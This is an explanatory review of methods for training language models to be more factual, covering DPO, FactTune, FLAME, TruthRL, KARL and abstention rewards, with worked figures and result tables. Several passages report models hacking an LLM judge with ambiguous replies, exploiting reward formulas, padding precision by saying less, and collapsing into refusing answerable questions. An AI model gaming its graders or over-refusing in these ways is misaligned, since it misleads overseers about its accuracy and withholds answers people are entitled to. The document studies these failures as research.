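FactTune and FLAME both train on their pairs with DPO, which was also one of Tulu 3's training stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the RLHF objective and showed that it needs no new answers from the policy during training. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

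where π₀ is the frozen starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the −log σ(βΔ) that Huang and colleagues criticised, with Δ written out in full:

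DPO loss = − log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

In the example, y⁺ is the short biography, y⁻ is the long one, and β is 0.1, the value used for FLAME. Before training, π and π₀ are the same model, so both logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the log probability of the short biography has risen by 4 and that of the long one has fallen by 6, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, so σ gives 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the short biography has 150 tokens, a rise of 4 makes each token only about 3% more probable on average.

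The pair's effect on the model's update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

Because the loss applies to whole answers, it makes the one false claim in the short biography more probable and the 18 true claims in the long one less probable. Over thousands of pairs, these unintended effects should partly cancel out, but training will reinforce accuracy along with any other feature that preferred answers tend to share, such as being short.

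### FactTune's two scores

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tested the procedure on biographies of well-known people and questions about common medical conditions. They sampled ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question, then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt. This gave 45 pairs of biographies per person, minus any ties.

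FactTune uses two kinds of score. The reference-based one is FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. It works only where a good reference text exists.

The other kind uses the model's own confidence and needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a specific question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw the answer "basketball". Llama 1 7B then answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. Suppose the question is when Ma was born, and the model answers 1955 in 70% of tries and 1953 in 30%. Maximum confidence is the largest share, 0.7. Expected confidence is the sum of the squared shares, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right if the model is well calibrated.

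Neither number depends on which year the biography gave, so a biography with 1953 gets the same score as one with 1955. A false answer that the model repeats in all 20 tries gets the highest score. The training therefore encourages the model to write about things it answers consistently, and only indirectly to get them right.

### FactTune's results

The results for Llama 2 7B are below. The counts are averages per answer, and the error rate is the share of claims that FActScore did not count as correct. For medical questions, a claim also had to be relevant to count as correct.

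| Model | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: false claims | Biographies: error rate | Medical: correct claims | Medical: false claims | Medical: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 38.1% |
| FactTune, reference-based | 19.3 | 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 19.1% |
| FactTune, expected confidence | 12.7 | 3.7 | 20.3% | 12.8 | 5.2 | 29.0% |
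| FactTune, maximum confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 29.4% |

The reference-based score worked best. Compared with SFT, it cut the error rate by 62% on biographies and 49% on medical questions, and the answers also contained more correct claims. The confidence scores gave roughly half the improvement, which is still notable for a method that uses no external references.

Compared with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own RLHF model, the reference-based cuts are 47% and 50%. The paper's abstract gives 53% for biographies, which doesn't match its table. Two other figures that are still cited, 58% and 40%, come from the 2023 preprint by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, which used a smaller test set.

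The comparison with Llama 2 Chat favours FactTune, because Meta trained Llama 2 Chat to handle all kinds of requests, whereas FactTune was trained on the type of question in the test. When Tian and colleagues applied the reference-based method to Llama 2 Chat, the error rate fell only from 22.6% to 17.9% on biographies and from 38.1% to 33.3% on medical questions. Training on one task and testing on the other helped even less, with error rates of 20.4% on biographies and 36.5% on medical questions.

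FActScore supplied both the training labels and the test results, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but a small human check suggests that most of the gain was real. People used the relevant Wikipedia article to count errors in 25 answers from each Llama 1 model. On biographies, they judged 58% of claims correct for SFT and 85% for FactTune. On medical questions, the shares were 66% and 84%. FActScore showed a similar gain on biographies but a larger one on medical questions (27 points, compared with 18 by the human count).

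GPT-4 judged the reference-based model's answers more fluent than the SFT model's in only 33% of comparisons, while the two confidence-based versions won 75% and 80%. The SFT model's sample biography of the film director Greta Gerwig included a made-up Tony nomination for *Lady Bird*. The reference-based model's version left that out but listed an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for the film, when her nominations were for directing and writing it.

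### What FLAME found wrong with ordinary training

FactTune dealt with one narrow task at a time. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a general assistant more factual, and began by looking for the steps in ordinary training that reduce its factual accuracy.

The first experiment in FLAME compared sources of training answers. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with a claim precision of 39.1%, or 55.4% when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages. Yet fine-tuning on these more precise biographies gave a model with a precision of 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% from fine-tuning on the biographies written without the passages.

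The difference was much larger with DPO. Precision was 41.6% when the preference pairs came from the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore. It fell to 23.5% when every preferred biography was written with Wikipedia and every rejected one without it, and the tuned model's biographies then contained an average of 34.9 false claims. Lin and colleagues attribute both results to facts the model did not know, which is the problem Schulman described.

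The two DPO runs differ in how the pairs were made as well as in where the answers came from, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the source. In the first run, the preferred and rejected biographies came from the same process and differed mainly in accuracy. In the second, the model could learn to imitate anything that distinguishes text written with Wikipedia, including a specific, well-informed style. The fine-tuning comparison avoids this problem, but its gap is only 2.2 points.

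The second fault lies in the preference reward. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant. The model then scored its own answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, coverage and clarity, and DPO trained it on the best and worst of each set. This made it much more helpful, and it beat its SFT version in 72.9% of comparisons. But its biographies became 22% longer, and while correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6, false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0. False claims also increased on two other sets of factual questions. Precision did not always fall, and it rose by three points on one of those sets, so the count of false claims shows the harm more clearly than the percentage does.

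### FLAME's remedy

FLAME changes both stages of training, but only for instructions that call for facts:

1. The SFT model judges whether answering an instruction needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, while "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" doesn't. This put about a third of the 3,200 instructions in the factual group.
2. For factual instructions, the pretrained model writes ten answers, guided by five similar instructions with human answers. These replace the human answer in fine-tuning. Other instructions keep theirs.
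3. For DPO, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions. The answers that it scores highest and lowest for helpfulness form one pair.
4. For factual instructions, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims form a second pair. The researchers drop this pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness.
5. DPO trains on both kinds of pair, drawing equally from each.

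The sorting is rough, since one of the paper's examples of a factual instruction is a request to solve a cubic equation, which Wikipedia is little help with. It still seems worth doing, because without it the fine-tuned model was both less helpful and slightly less factual. In the DPO stage, leaving out the sorting made biographies a little more precise but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

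The fact-check is also rough. Min and colleagues' automatic FActScore comes within 2 percentage points of human judgement when averaged over a model's answers, but a ranking has to be right about individual answers. Lin and colleagues ranked single answers by the number of errors their checker found and compared this with a ranking based on human annotations. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.34. Without ties, that would mean the two rankings ordered about two thirds of pairs the same way. FLAME uses only the best and worst of four answers, so it should get the order wrong less often.

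### Factuality and helpfulness together

Helpfulness in the table is the share of 805 varied instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the standard model's. The standard model was trained with SFT and DPO for helpfulness only. "Factual questions" are the 241 of these instructions that call for facts.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Helpfulness | Biographies: correct / false claims | Biographies: precision | Factual questions: correct / false claims | Factual questions: precision |
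|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 16.7 / 29.0 | 38.6% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 22.9 / 34.6 | 41.6% |
| Standard SFT, DPO for factuality only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 17.5 / 19.0 | 48.2% |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 24.1 / 25.5 | 48.7% |

Compared with standard training, FLAME raised precision by 5.6 points on biographies and 7.1 on factual questions with no loss of helpfulness. It removed 19% of the false claims in biographies and slightly increased the number of correct ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and reproduced the gain in factuality but not the result on helpfulness.

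Switching to the model's own answers in fine-tuning raised precision by 4.0 points on biographies and 2.3 points on factual questions. Adding the factuality pairs alone raised it by 2.6 points on biographies and 3.4 points on factual questions. The fine-tuning step may not help other models, since Becker and colleagues found that it slightly lowered precision for Qwen 3 4B.

FLAME recovered only part of the factual accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Its biographies still contained more false claims than correct ones, and more false claims than the plain SFT model's. When the pretrained model was shown five example biographies and given no further training, 53.1% of its claims were correct, a higher share than for any of the fine-tuned versions. But it wrote much less, with 15.3 correct claims per biography compared with FLAME's 25.9. FLAME also made little difference to short answers. Multiple-choice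 accuracy on TruthfulQA did not improve, and scores on exam questions and school mathematics fell by about a point or less.

### The incentive to say less

Min and colleagues warned that a model can score well on precision by stating fewer facts, and FactTune's results include an example. On biographies by Llama 1, FactTune with maximum confidence had a precision of 81.9%, just ahead of the reference-based version's 81.2% and also higher than SFT's. But it made only 9.7 correct claims per biography, compared with 14.5 for the reference-based version and 13.5 for SFT.

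In FLAME's experiments, DPO for factuality alone had a similar effect. Compared with standard training, the model made 11.1 fewer false claims per biography, but also 4.8 fewer correct ones, and it became less helpful overall.

A shorter answer is sometimes better. Asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model produced a detailed biography full of errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one. In the example of the two biographies, suppose a true claim is worth 1 point to the reader and a false one takes away p points. The long biography is then worth 18 − 6p and the short one 9 − p, so the short one is better only if p is greater than 1.8. A reader who will check everything anyway may well prefer the long one, but the precision score always ranks the short one higher.

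Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive from the pairs in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a later Meta paper with several of the same researchers. They kept a pair only if the two answers differed by no more than about 10% in length, which would exclude the two biographies above, and by more than 10 points in precision. After SFT and DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8% across six test sets, and the number of correct claims per answer rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7.

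However, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. A count of correct claims doesn't show whether those claims answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the group's model in an early reinforcement learning experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many accurate facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward that also compares each answer's overall quality with the original model's. Precision was about the same (68.1%), and the win rate rose to 54.4%.

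### From whole answers to single facts

FactTune's modest transfer between biographies and medicine was an early sign that factuality training can generalise poorly. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama chat models on biography pairs with DPO and four related methods. The models' biographies generally improved, but on other kinds of question their performance improved minimally or fell, by as much as 8.47%. The researchers compared the tokens that the models favoured before and after training, and found about a third as many changes on open-ended questions about other topics as on biographies, suggesting that the training had taught the models little that applied beyond biographies.

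Yuan and colleagues suspected that a preference between whole paragraphs doesn't show a model which fact was wrong. They added pairs about single facts that the model judged correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, and performance rose by an average of 3.45% across familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Mask-DPO* (2025) still trains on whole answers but ignores false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one. In the earlier example, training would no longer make the short biography's false claim more probable. In the same study, a wider range of topics in the training data helped more than a larger number of questions.

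Other work uses the automatic check differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses DPO with FActScore as one of its baselines and reports recall as well as precision, so a model no longer looks better just for saying less. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from existing preference data and labels each answer as factual or not. If annotators preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one, the method swaps the two before training.

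## TruthRL: rewarding "I don't know" above a wrong answer

FactTune and FLAME train on long answers, which a model can improve by leaving out doubtful claims. On a short factual question, the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines, so a developer can set a separate reward for each outcome. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The method, from the University of Virginia and Meta, first appeared in September 2025.

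### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model has probability p of being right, then

expected reward for answering = p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses k, and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability p of being correct is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers. This result, known as Chow's rule, dates from 1970.

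A developer who wants a threshold of t needs a penalty of k = t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing and proposes stating the threshold in the prompt. It mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, where the formula gives 3.

A binary reward has no such threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns −1, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, while abstaining earns −1. Answering is better by 2p, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than saying "I don't know".

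### How GRPO compares answers

Chow's rule describes the best possible policy, but whether training reaches it depends on the algorithm. TruthRL uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), originated in DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many earlier systems train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the policy should expect. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the critic is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO does without it by comparing several answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers, and each one gets an advantage:

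advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update and keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and produces one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The binary rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The three-way rewards have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

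| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

These figures come from dividing the sum of the squared deviations by four, the group size. Some programs divide by three instead, which would shrink every advantage by 13%. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect GRPO's estimates.

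The binary reward discourages the abstention as much as a wrong answer, while the three-way reward slightly encourages it. If the group had two correct answers and one wrong one, the abstention's advantage would be −0.30. The advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is the same 50% threshold. Wei and colleagues say that every group with an abstention and a correct answer penalises abstention, but the group in the table is a counterexample.

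### What TruthRL changed

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They ran every experiment with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

The table gives shares of all questions, averaged over the four test sets. The share declined is 100% minus the published rates of right and wrong answers.

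| Model | Training | No retrieval: right / wrong / declined | With retrieval: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (prompt only) | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO, binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
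| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None (prompt only) | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0.0 | 40.9 / 59.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 37.7 / 35.6 / 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO, binary reward | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

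TruthRL cut wrong answers by between 61% and 79% compared with the untrained models. Llama with retrieval also gave more right answers, while the share of right answers fell by between 1 and 4 percentage points for the other three combinations of model and retrieval setting. The paper's headline figures come from Llama with retrieval on CRAG, where wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

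Comparing TruthRL with untrained models is lenient, because reinforcement learning can also improve accuracy. With retrieval, Llama's share of right answers was 7.8 points lower under TruthRL than under the binary reward, and its share of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 27% as much harm as a right answer does good. Wei and colleagues rank the methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score equals the average three-way reward, so the ranking favours the model trained on that reward.

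The extra abstentions were mostly on questions where abstaining was appropriate. On a subset of CRAG where almost no method found the right answer, TruthRL declined 84.5% of questions and answered the rest wrongly, while the models trained with SFT or the binary reward answered nearly all the questions wrongly. The training did not include school mathematics, but TruthRL's accuracy on it still rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, whereas the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems.

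Gains were smaller for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. With retrieval, its share of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its share of right answers stayed at about 51%.

The results depended heavily on the judge. When a simple matching rule replaced the language model as judge during training, the policy declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A matching rule marks many correct answers wrong because of their wording, so answering probably had a lower expected reward than declining on almost every question.

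Training on fresh answers also mattered. DPO on a fixed set of pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating DPO with new pairs reduced this to 31.7% after three rounds, but the error rate rose to 42.8% after the fourth.

### Refusals lost to a binary reward

Developers routinely use binary rewards to train models on mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects refusals. They trained four Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition problems with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but they gave a point only for a correct solution.

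Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined no more than 1% after training.

To restore the refusals, Shi and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, make some of the training problems unsolvable, for instance by replacing "the numbers from 1 to 2015" in a problem about subsets with "some positive integers". Only a refusal earned the point on these problems. When unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training data, the basic Qwen 2.5 7B model declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 1% with ordinary training. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained only on mathematics. Accuracy fell by 2 points on school mathematics and by 8 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model learned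 almost nothing from the 10% mix and needed 30% unsolvable problems.

The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Shi and colleagues did not report how often their models refused factual questions that have answers. The reward was also still binary for solvable problems, with a refusal earning the same 0 as a wrong solution. A model can learn from this reward to recognise a faulty question, but it has no incentive to admit that a sound question is too hard.

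### Collapse into refusal

The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. In *KARL*, a paper from Tsinghua University, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on NaturalQuestions, without retrieval. Abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell. With 64 questions per update, the model soon declined every question. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still fell early in training.

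Gao and colleagues traced the problem to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, which were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. An abstention always has a positive advantage in such a group. With one abstention and three wrong answers, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so the abstention gets the same boost that the only correct answer got under the binary reward. The model therefore learns to decline before it has much chance to find correct answers. Once it declines everything, every response in a group earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and learning stops.

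KARL makes the reward depend on what else is in the group:

- If at least one of the eight answers is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1.
- If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

In the worked group of four, this changes the abstention's advantage from +0.30 to −0.58, the same value as under the binary reward. But in groups without a correct answer, abstaining gets the same boost as before, because standardising the rewards removes the difference between an abstention reward of 0 and one of 1.

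KARL therefore has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training. The other half use KARL's reward, which preserves some abstentions. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, and the model learns to decline to answer the ones it still gets wrong.

The table shows results on NaturalQuestions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that was not in the training data. The three-way column gives results from the Tsinghua group's own run of TruthRL's reward.

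| Model and test set | Prompt only: right / wrong / declined | Binary | Three-way | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
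| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |

KARL's advantage over the three-way reward is clearest for Llama on BioASQ, where it gave 18.7 points more right answers and 5.5 points more wrong ones. For Qwen on NaturalQuestions, it gave 14.4 points more right answers but 19.1 points more wrong ones. If a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right one counts in its favour, the three-way reward did better there. Gao and colleagues score KARL much higher in that case (51.3 to 26.0) because their reliability score penalises frequent abstention more heavily.

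The ablations suggest that KARL's results depend mostly on the first stage. Llama trained with KARL's reward alone got 36.0% of NaturalQuestions right and declined 50.0%, much as it did with the plain three-way reward. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

KARL also depends on the group being large enough to show what the model knows. If a model gets a question right on 20% of tries, a group of eight tries will contain no right answer 17% of the time, and a group of four 41% of the time. With groups of four, Llama declined 56.8% of questions and got only 32.2% right. When it was trained on easy questions, almost every group contained a correct answer, and the model declined only 0.5% of questions and got 51.0% wrong.

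When a language model judged all three outcomes, the policy learned to hack the reward by writing ambiguous replies that contained an answer but could also pass for an abstention. The judge counted such a reply as correct if the answer was right, and the reply was not penalised if the answer was wrong. Gao and colleagues prevented this by first searching replies for phrases such as "I don't know" and passing only the rest to the judge.

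*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the incentive to the difficulty of the question. It calculates the usual advantages for the three-way reward, then adds 1 − 2p to the abstention's advantage, where p is the share of attempted answers that were correct. In the worked group, one of three attempts was correct, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. KARL would make it negative, so when the model gets a question right only occasionally, TIAR encourages abstaining and KARL discourages it.

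TIAR's gains were small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of whether models decline to answer when they should, it beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run. The paper claims the best scores in five of six categories, but TIAR reaches five only if ties count and each category uses the better result from two models. TIAR led or tied in at most three categories on either model alone.

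### Why some runs collapse and others do not

TruthRL used the same reward and did not collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, where their analysis finds that collapse requires a mix of training questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. TruthRL's Llama with retrieval started with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG. On NaturalQuestions without retrieval, both of KARL's starting models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and Qwen, which had the worse balance, ended up declining more. Some of that difference is appropriate, since a model that knows less should decline more often.

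The harm comes from declining questions the model could have answered. A network shares parameters across questions, so training it to decline many hard ones can also make it decline easy ones. Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a mix of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when made to answer. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the hard questions did not contribute to the reward, the median stayed at 1.000.

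The drift penalty pulls the model back towards the starting model, which answered almost everything, but this pull weakens as the model stops answering. Both the pull and the reward's effect on the decision to answer contain the factor P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when P is one half and about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

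GRPO can also make the size of the penalty irrelevant. When a model declines nearly every question, most groups contain at most one attempted answer. In a group of four with one attempt, the attempt's advantage is +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whatever the value of k. The threshold is then 50% even if the developer set k = 3 to get 75%, so training encourages some of the guesses that the penalty was meant to prevent. TruthRL is unaffected because it uses k = 1, which already gives a threshold of 50%.

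Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions that met the conditions for collapse, and their models declined to answer by outputting a fixed first token rather than in their own words. The experiments therefore show that collapse can happen in a real language model, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Developers can also keep the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and change the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of *a*, answering is worthwhile when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *a*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. The threshold for *p* is therefore (1 + *a*)/2.

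In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four reward values for "I don't know", which they added as a fifth option to four-option medical entrance-exam questions. They used GRPO to train two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
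| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The threshold predicts the zeros in the −0.5 row, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so earns −0.5 on average. At the higher rewards, Granite collapsed into refusal. It was initially right on less than half of the questions, so answering everything would have lost points at a reward of 0 or 0.3.

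Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. The table doesn't support this for Qwen. Compared with the untrained model, which could also decline to answer, a reward of −0.25 gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones. A reward of 0 left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged and lowered the share of right answers by about 10 points. Only a reward of 0.3 clearly reduced wrong answers, and it lowered the share of right answers by 17 points. The trained models were tested on only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

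On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to abstain at all. Before training, the model declined 0.03% of the problems, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reward. Fine-tuning it first on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" got it to abstain but greatly reduced its accuracy. The final model declined 39% of the problems and got 35% right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

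TruthRL's results from varying the reward for abstaining are more encouraging. On CRAG with retrieval, Wei and colleagues found that Llama answered 26.9% of questions wrongly when abstaining earned −0.5, 19.4% when it earned 0, and 15.8% when it earned 0.5. It answered 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5% correctly. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 therefore removed very few right answers, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

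### Rewarding stated confidence

Another option is to make the model answer every question during training and say how confident it is. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers after training, and can change the threshold without training again. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward of this kind because binary rewards often make models worse calibrated. It combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes:

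reward = α × correct − (correct − c)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence, and α is the weight on being right. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 0.3 and 0.57 when it states 0.9, so it is penalised less for stating its confidence accurately.

The weight on correctness is essential because with α = 0, the same model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. Che and colleagues show that α should be greater than 1, and they used 2 in their test. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the kind of question mix that had made the model stop answering under the three-way reward. Its accuracy improved, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state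 with a small added component, so the test does not show whether a model can learn to state it reliably in words.

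## Penalties on single claims and reasoning steps

TruthRL's reward suits questions with one short answer, which the model gets right, gets wrong or declines to give. A biography with 24 claims may have 18 right and six wrong, and reinforcement learning has to turn that mixture into a single number. Researchers have tried several formulas since 2025, mostly with GRPO, and their models have learned to exploit many of them.

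The need for such penalties grew with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen 2.5 32B's. They suspect this is because the reasoning models' reinforcement learning rewarded mathematics and coding but ignored factuality.

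### One contradiction scores zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed the simplest formula, a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

reward = 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer, otherwise 0

It works in three steps:

1. Before training, a Google search collects up to ten web pages for each prompt. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
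2. For each answer that the policy writes, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
3. Another model, Qwen3 32B, compares the whole answer with the passages and looks for contradictions.

The abstract describes this as a reward for entirely correct answers, but the judge's instructions also give full marks to answers with claims that are missing from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict them. A biography with an invented childhood pet would probably lose no marks. One wrong date is penalised as heavily as twenty.

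The rule also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims only 12% of the time.

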